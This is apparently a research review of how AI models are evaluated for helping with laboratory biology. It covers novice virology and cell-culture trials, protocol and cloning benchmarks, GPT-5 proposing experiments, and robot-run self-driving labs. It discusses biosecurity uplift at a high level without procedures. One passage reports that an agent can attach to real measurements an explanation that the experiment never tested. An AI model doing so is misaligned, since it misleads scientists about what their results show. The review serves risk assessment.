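The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in December 2025, is more positive about AI's help in the laboratory. In AISI's internal studies, novices with a language model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who consulted it more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. AISI published no figures for either finding and didn't say how often novices succeeded without a model, so readers can't work out how much the models helped.

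People who ask more questions may succeed more often because the answers are good, or because persistent people both ask more and work harder. Active Site looked for the same pattern among people growing cells and found no clear relationship between the amount of AI use and success, but its estimate was too imprecise to contradict AISI's finding.

AISI reports that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable procedure for a virology task, compared with a group that had only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). A ratio of odds can sound larger than the change in success rate. If 20% of the internet group had written a workable procedure, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54% of the AI group had, which is 2.7 times the success rate. This is still a large effect, but nobody in that comparison had to carry out the procedure.

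### Larger gains at a computer

Beginners also gain far more from AI when the whole task takes place on a computer. In *LLM novice uplift on dual-use in silico biology tasks* (2026), novices worked on biology problems for up to 13 hours, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet.

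The bottom of that interval is just above the top of Active Site's interval for a typical bench task. But one ratio compares the accuracy of answers and the other compares success rates, so they aren't on the same scale. A high success rate without AI also limits the possible ratio. Since 55% of the internet group grew cells, even an AI that made everyone succeed would have raised that rate by a factor of only 1.8. On the tasks where fewer than 20% succeeded without AI, a fourfold gain was possible, but none appeared.

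One likely reason is that an AI can do a computer task by itself. In the computer study, models working alone often did better than novices who used them, so a novice could score well by copying the model's answer. In a laboratory, a novice with a good answer still has to do all the physical work. Participants in both of Active Site's groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like.

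Novices may also not know what to ask a chatbot or how to spot a bad answer, whereas in most biology tests experts write the questions and phrase them precisely. Over the eight weeks of Active Site's trial, participants with AI came to see it as less useful, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped them.

### The skill of the user

A trial like this measures the model and the person together, much as an agent's score depends on its harness. Participants exchanged anywhere from almost no text to 1.4 million tokens with the models. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although the models could examine images and AISI had found them better than experts at answering troubleshooting questions about laboratory photographs.

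In a post by one of the trial's researchers, METR argues that such trials may therefore underestimate what people could do with the same models after more practice or with better software. That is plausible, but Active Site's results don't show that heavier users did better, and its participants had already taken a course. If AI companies build tools that show beginners what to do and check their work through a camera, the effect of AI help could change even if the underlying models don't improve.

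### Cost, delay and safe substitutes

Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took four people's full attention for more than a year. METR thinks the shortage of people who can run such a trial is a bigger obstacle than money, since one well-known written biology test cost more, an estimated $2.9 million.

Four new leading models came out during the trial. Participants got access to GPT-5 after six weeks and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end, so the results mostly describe models from the first half of 2025. The paper appeared in February 2026, the same month as Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon on software tasks was about seven times that of Claude Opus 4. Nobody knows how to estimate from such an increase how much more a model would help with lab work. The studies at Active Site, Los Alamos and AISI all used models released by October 2025,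 so they can't show what a beginner could do with the models of late 2026.

METR proposes running a trial about every six months and using faster written tests to check each new model in between. This would work only if a company could still tighten its safeguards after a trial revealed a danger, as it can with a model that runs on its own servers but not with one whose weights people have already downloaded. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so including another model adds little. However, if participants can switch freely between models, as they could in Active Site's trial, researchers can't easily tell which one helped.

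In Active Site's weeks-long trial, 12 people in the internet group and 13 in the AI group left early or missed too many sessions. Because these numbers were nearly equal, dropout probably doesn't explain the lack of a difference between the groups. The researchers counted these people as failures unless they had already succeeded, which keeps the comparison fair but lowers both success rates. Among those who stayed, 6.3% of the AI group and 7.8% of the internet group completed the core tasks.

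For safety, the trial used a harmless virus that can't reproduce on its own and is generally easier to make than influenza. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and never had to buy materials or combine the separate tasks into one project. Their work was therefore easier than a real attempt to build a dangerous virus. But they had only 156 hours, couldn't study between sessions and couldn't ask anyone for help, while a determined person could keep trying for a year. METR says it isn't yet clear whether trials overestimate or underestimate the effect of AI in the real world.

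*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that novices are probably the wrong people to study if the concern is a threat to humanity's survival. METR agrees that the trial covers only one kind of threat and wants researchers to start testing whether AI helps teams of experts. Such trials would be harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and new research has no simple pass mark. The results from novices may not apply to experts, since a trained biologist can often recognise a wrong material before ordering it and so may get more from the same advice.

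## Evaluations in which an AI plans or directs laboratory experiments

In the trials with novices, a person decided what to do at the bench and could ask a model for advice. Other evaluations put the model in charge of the plan. They differ in how much of the remaining work people do:

| Evaluation | What the model does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| On paper | Answers questions about a protocol (a written laboratory procedure), or writes or revises one | Write the tasks and the marking scheme; nobody does the experiment |
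| Proposing experiments | Chooses experiments, studies the results and chooses the next ones | Handle all the materials and report the measurements |
| Directing machines | Chooses experiments and sends them to automated equipment | Prepare and load materials, maintain the machines and often write their instructions |

When an evaluation grades only an AI's written protocol, a good result is weak evidence that the experiment would work, because a protocol that looks right to an expert can still fail in the laboratory.

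### Protocols on paper

*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) gives models 1,912 biology research tasks, most of which involve finding and reading papers, databases and DNA sequences. Only 125 concern faulty protocols, in which an expert plants an error, such as a wrong incubation temperature, and describes the bad result it would cause. The model has to name the error. Another 14 tasks ask for a complete plan to assemble a piece of DNA, and a program checks the plan by simulation. Models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower than on the matching parts of the original LAB-Bench from 2024, which offered multiple-choice answers.

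A scientist who adapts a protocol usually has several reasonable options, whereas a planted error has one right answer. Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) work for Benchling, whose software many biologists use to record experiments. For *BenchBench-Protocol*, they compared 96 published protocols with versions that users had adapted for their own work, and turned the differences into 149 questions, each with a list of points that a good answer should cover. Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the available credit, and the other eight models earned between 34.1% and 47.1%.

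Nobody tried the answers in a laboratory, so the 59% score can't be read as the share of the model's protocols that would work. No scientists took the test for comparison, and the questions were harder than most everyday adjustments. The marking scheme is also based on what one scientist did, perhaps with the materials on hand, so an equally good alternative could lose points. The models did relatively well at drawing conclusions from evidence and worse when the answer depended on an expert's unwritten sense of what usually works.

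Simulators can catch some plans that look right but are wrong. *BenchBench-Cloning* (Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues, October 2026) gave models 50 tasks that required planning the assembly of a DNA molecule from listed materials. A simulator followed each plan and passed it only if it produced the right molecule and nothing else. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing on 27% of its attempts. With ten attempts per task, it solved 36 of the 50 tasks at least once. It would have solved about 48 if every task had been equally hard, so some tasks were largely beyond it. Ten attempts are much less useful to a scientist without such a simulator, because a mistake in a cloning plan may not show up until after days or weeks of work.

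In another 15 tasks, models had to decide which DNA molecules an experiment needed. In one of these, 38 of 39 submissions contained the same four molecules, all correctly built. Every submission lacked a fifth molecule, a control needed to rule out a rival explanation, although several models mentioned that explanation in their answers.

Other evaluations let the model see results before choosing more experiments, using existing data in place of a laboratory. In *Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026), an agent orders batches of experiments and receives measurements that scientists published earlier or, in one of the six projects, predictions from a statistical model. To pass, the agent must find enough good designs and deliver a program that predicts which untested designs would do well. The second condition matters because, in one project, a simple strategy that ignored every measurement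 still found enough good designs. The best of ten agents passed 72% of its trials, but agents passed the hardest project in only five of 30 attempts.

Physicists have built a similar test of how well agents use laboratory instruments. Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments*, turned recordings from real experiments into 37 tasks with virtual instruments. Agents met 70% to 83% of the criteria for taking measurements but only 28% to 46% of those for analysing them. When the researchers gave agents clean data and no instruments to run, Claude Opus 4.6's analysis score rose from 46% to 79%. Much of the model's difficulty with analysis therefore came from having to plan and run the measurements in the same session. The virtual instruments don't yet reproduce effects such as drift, so agents' measurement scores might also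 be lower with real instruments.

### GPT-5 proposes and people do the experiments

In 2025, OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, tested whether GPT-5 could improve a routine and harmless cloning procedure, in which scientists join two pieces of DNA and get bacteria to take up and copy the result. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 proposed changes, studied the results and proposed more. Scientists carried out the reactions, counted the bacterial colonies that grew and uploaded the data. They used fixed prompts and gave the model no guidance beyond clarifying questions.

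The final procedure produced 79 times as many correct clones as the standard one from the same amount of DNA. This gain combines improvements from two separate searches. For the joining step, GPT-5 proposed eight to ten reactions in each of five rounds, 44 in total, and the best was 2.6 times as efficient as the standard reaction. For the uptake step, it proposed 13 changes in a single round, and the best was 36 times as efficient. Most of the gain therefore came from the search in which GPT-5 had no earlier results to learn from, so the 2.6-fold gain is a better measure of what it achieved by learning from experiments.

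In the first screen, the scientists measured each reaction only once, so a reaction could score well by chance. If none of the 44 changes had any effect, but each measurement had a one-in-20 chance of looking like a large improvement, there would be a 90% chance of at least one false positive. OpenAI retested the eight best reactions, and many improved efficiency less than they had in the screen. The retest confirmed the improvement from one fifth-round reaction, which became the 2.6-fold result. The final figures come from three independent repeats.

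The winning reaction added two proteins and also changed the temperature and timing. To check whether the proteins mattered, the scientists left out one of them, then both, and efficiency fell each time. This is good evidence that the proteins contribute, but it doesn't show how, so GPT-5's detailed explanation remains a hypothesis, as OpenAI acknowledges. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns more generally that an agent can run a correct protocol, get a real measurement and attach an explanation that the experiment never tested.

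OpenAI says the gains are specific to this set-up and that people still have to run the protocols. It doesn't expect the new reaction to replace the standard one for most purposes, because the standard one is simpler and more robust. The experiment compared GPT-5's ideas only with the standard procedure. No biologist or simpler search program was tested under the same conditions, so the experiment can't show that GPT-5 was better than either. An earlier published improvement to this type of reaction was about 2.5-fold, nearly the same as GPT-5's.

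### Machines that carry out the plan

Coscientist (2023) was an early system in which a language model directed laboratory machines. It connected GPT-4 to automated equipment, literature searches and a tool for running code. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), its developers tested it on six tasks, including improving a chemical reaction, and described it as semi-autonomous. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports that agents have since operated an X-ray instrument and a robotic materials station.

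A system described as "autonomous" can still involve a lot of human work. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that a system isn't necessarily less autonomous because a person watches it and can press an emergency stop, but is less autonomous if a person must approve each routine physical step. Even without such approvals, people may do a lot of work between rounds of experiments, as they did in OpenAI's project with Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company that runs an automated laboratory in Boston.

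*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes an attempt to make a standard test protein more cheaply in a mixture of cell extract, DNA and chemicals, without living cells. GPT-5 chose the contents of hundreds of small reactions at a time, and a program rejected designs that the machines couldn't carry out. Robots then mixed and measured the reactions, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round.

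Ginkgo's staff loaded the machines and wrote all the instructions for them, so GPT-5 decided what went into a reaction but not how the robots made it. When identical reactions gave very different results in the first round, staff changed the chemical stocks so that the robots could dispense them more accurately. They also bought ingredients that GPT-5 suggested, and later improved the cell extract and the DNA.

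After six rounds in six months, the cost of the protein fell to $422 a gram, 40% below the best earlier report of $698, and each litre yielded 27% more protein. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) emphasises that GPT-5 needed only three rounds to set this record once it had a computer, a web browser and the relevant papers. But GPT-5 got these at about the same time as the better extract, the better DNA and much fuller data, and the published results can't separate the effects of these changes.

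The 40% figure comes from tests that staff ran by hand in small tubes, not from the automated reactions. They compared the best mixtures with values from another laboratory's paper, which is weaker evidence than a side-by-side test with the same extract. In the automated plates, the cheapest mixture made about 0.29 grams of protein per litre, only slightly more than the roughly 0.25 grams estimated for the earlier record. Another of GPT-5's mixtures made 0.72 grams, nearly three times that estimate, though results varied widely between repeats.

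OpenAI cautions that the work covers one protein and one production system. When staff used one of the new mixtures to make 12 other proteins, a standard test detected only six of them, although a different test detected nine. Smith and colleagues found fundamental flaws in GPT-5's designs for only two of 480 plates. In one, GPT-5 made a unit conversion error, and the robots filled every reaction with only two sugars.

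*A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a much simpler experiment than OpenAI's two. Unlike them, it compared an AI with Bayesian optimisation, a standard statistical method for choosing experiments. A robot mixed food colouring and water to match the light absorption of a target mixture. Either Claude Opus 5 or Bayesian optimisation chose the 48 mixtures in each run, which took about four hours and needed no human help. Claude wasn't told that the task involved colours, so it couldn't rely on facts about how colours mix.

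| Target | Mixtures needed by Claude Opus 5 | Mixtures needed by Bayesian optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21 |
| 2 | 23 | 34 |
| 3 | 11 | No match in 48 |

Claude won on all three targets, but each method had only one run per target. The statistical method also had to start with 12 random mixtures, while Claude could choose its own and started with an even blend and the four pure liquids. On the first two targets, Claude's lead was 11 mixtures, fewer than the 12 random ones, so a better start for the statistical method might have removed much of that lead. The random start is less likely to explain the statistical method's failure on the third target. Two of the researchers work for the robot's maker, which has more reason to favour the robot than to favour either method of choosing mixtures.

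*A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes ProtoPilot, a system that turns a scientist's goal into a protocol and then into code for laboratory robots. On 294 tasks, 96.6% of its programs passed automatic checks for problems such as impossible volumes, compared with at most 35% for general-purpose models. These checks show that a robot can run the program, but not that the experiment will work, so the developers also ran some physical experiments. In one set, ProtoPilot produced 15 of 16 intended DNA variants. In another, two steps failed, and ProtoPilot revised the protocol and succeeded on a later attempt. That recovery is more informative than the 96.6% pass rate, but it is one example from the system's own developers.

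### Why physical results are hard to repeat

Laboratory materials vary even when their labels are the same, unlike copies of a software environment. At Ginkgo, the spread between supposedly identical reactions was initially over 40% of their average, and it fell to a typical 17% only after staff changed the stocks. OpenAI suspects that some promising reactions in the cloning test failed to repeat because they were sensitive to small differences in the bacteria or in how people handled the DNA.

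That handling is a skill, and written protocols leave out much of it. Unlike a command typed into a terminal, the same protocol can give very different results depending on whether a person or a robot carries it out. OpenAI had a robot repeat part of the cloning test. One of GPT-5's early changes improved efficiency 2.13-fold for the robot and 2.39-fold for people, but the robot got only about a tenth as many colonies. OpenAI lists liquid handling, temperature control and the finer points of manual technique as things to improve.

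Laboratory feedback is also slow. A coding agent can run a test, see an error and try again within a minute, while each cycle of the cloning test took one or two days. Five rounds therefore needed at least five to ten days, and a careless mistake could waste a whole round. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026) lists noisy and delayed feedback and the expense of each experiment among the basic difficulties of automated laboratories.

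An evaluator also can't reset a laboratory the way they can reset a virtual machine, and a wrong command to a real instrument can destroy a sample or damage the instrument. For this reason, the software that Cai and colleagues built asks a person to approve an agent's changes to real instruments, but in their virtual tests it approved every change automatically. The tests therefore gave agents more freedom than they would have in a real laboratory.

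When researchers can repeat each test only a few times, the best result from a large search can look better than it is. Each plate at Ginkgo held 78 mixtures, with four reactions of each. If the reactions varied by 17% and all 78 mixtures were equally good, the best-looking one would still seem about 20% better than average. Retesting the winners, as both of OpenAI's teams did, corrects for this. Software evaluators face the same problem, but they can usually add a hundred runs and pay only for the computing.

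A large gain can also reflect a poor starting point. Suppose a standard protocol yields 100 colonies for an expert and ten for a less practised researcher, and a new protocol yields 120 for both. The improvement is 1.2-fold for the expert and 12-fold for the other researcher. Readers can therefore learn little about the quality of the final procedure from a ratio such as 79-fold unless they also know how well the original worked. In the language-model speedrun that METR used, anyone can download the record-holding program and rerun it, but a laboratory that wants to start from the best known protocol must first reproduce another group's materials and technique.

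### What a laboratory time horizon would need

Nobody appears to have published a time horizon for laboratory work. Fitting METR's curve requires many tasks of very different lengths, each with a human completion time and a clear pass mark. The closest equivalent is Wen and Liu's estimate that an expert would need eight to 12 hours for each of their six projects. These times were not measured, and their range is too narrow to show how success changes with task length. The agents also chose experiments without having to carry them out.

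An evaluator would first have to decide whether to count waiting time. A biologist who spends three hours preparing cells, leaves them for two nights and then spends an hour measuring them has done four hours of work over about two days. If waiting counted, an agent could be credited with a two-day horizon mainly because cells grow slowly. *ADEPTS* (2025), a general framework for describing agents, counts only active time, which seems the better rule here too.

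Some waiting is still work, though, because a person has to watch the experiment and be ready to act. *Roboclock* (2026), a benchmark for robots, includes 16 laboratory tasks that depend on timing, such as stopping the flow of a liquid as soon as an indicator changes colour. An evaluator would need to record separately the time people spend handling materials, watching, planning and analysing, and the time when they are free to leave.

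Measuring a laboratory task by the time a person would need requires deciding which part of that person's work the model replaces. For example, a person might need an hour to choose 48 dye mixtures and four hours to make them. If the model only chooses the mixtures and a robot makes them, calling this a five-hour task credits the model with four hours of human work that the robot replaced. An evaluator could compare the model's planning with human planning time alone, and have skilled technicians carry out every plan in the same way. A time horizon for the model and robot together could include the physical work, but changing the robot could then change the result even if the model stayed the same.

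Even if it is measured accurately, the time a task takes a person might be a poor predictor of whether an AI will succeed. It already predicts success less well for desktop work than for programming. On *OSWorld 2.0*, 44.4% of the tasks that people rated easy were hard for agents, and only 11.1% were easy for agents. In a laboratory, a person can pick up a tube in a second, but a robot may fail at it. A model can do in minutes a calculation that takes a biologist all afternoon. Before fitting a curve, the evaluator would have to test whether tasks that take people longer are also harder for the AI.

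Another problem is the number of runs. Forty tasks with six attempts each make 240 experiments. If each takes a week and a laboratory can run ten at once, evaluating one model would take 24 weeks, and its developer would probably have replaced it by then. Replaying old measurements instead of running new experiments would remove most of the delay, but the resulting time horizon would apply only to choosing experiments, not to getting them to work.
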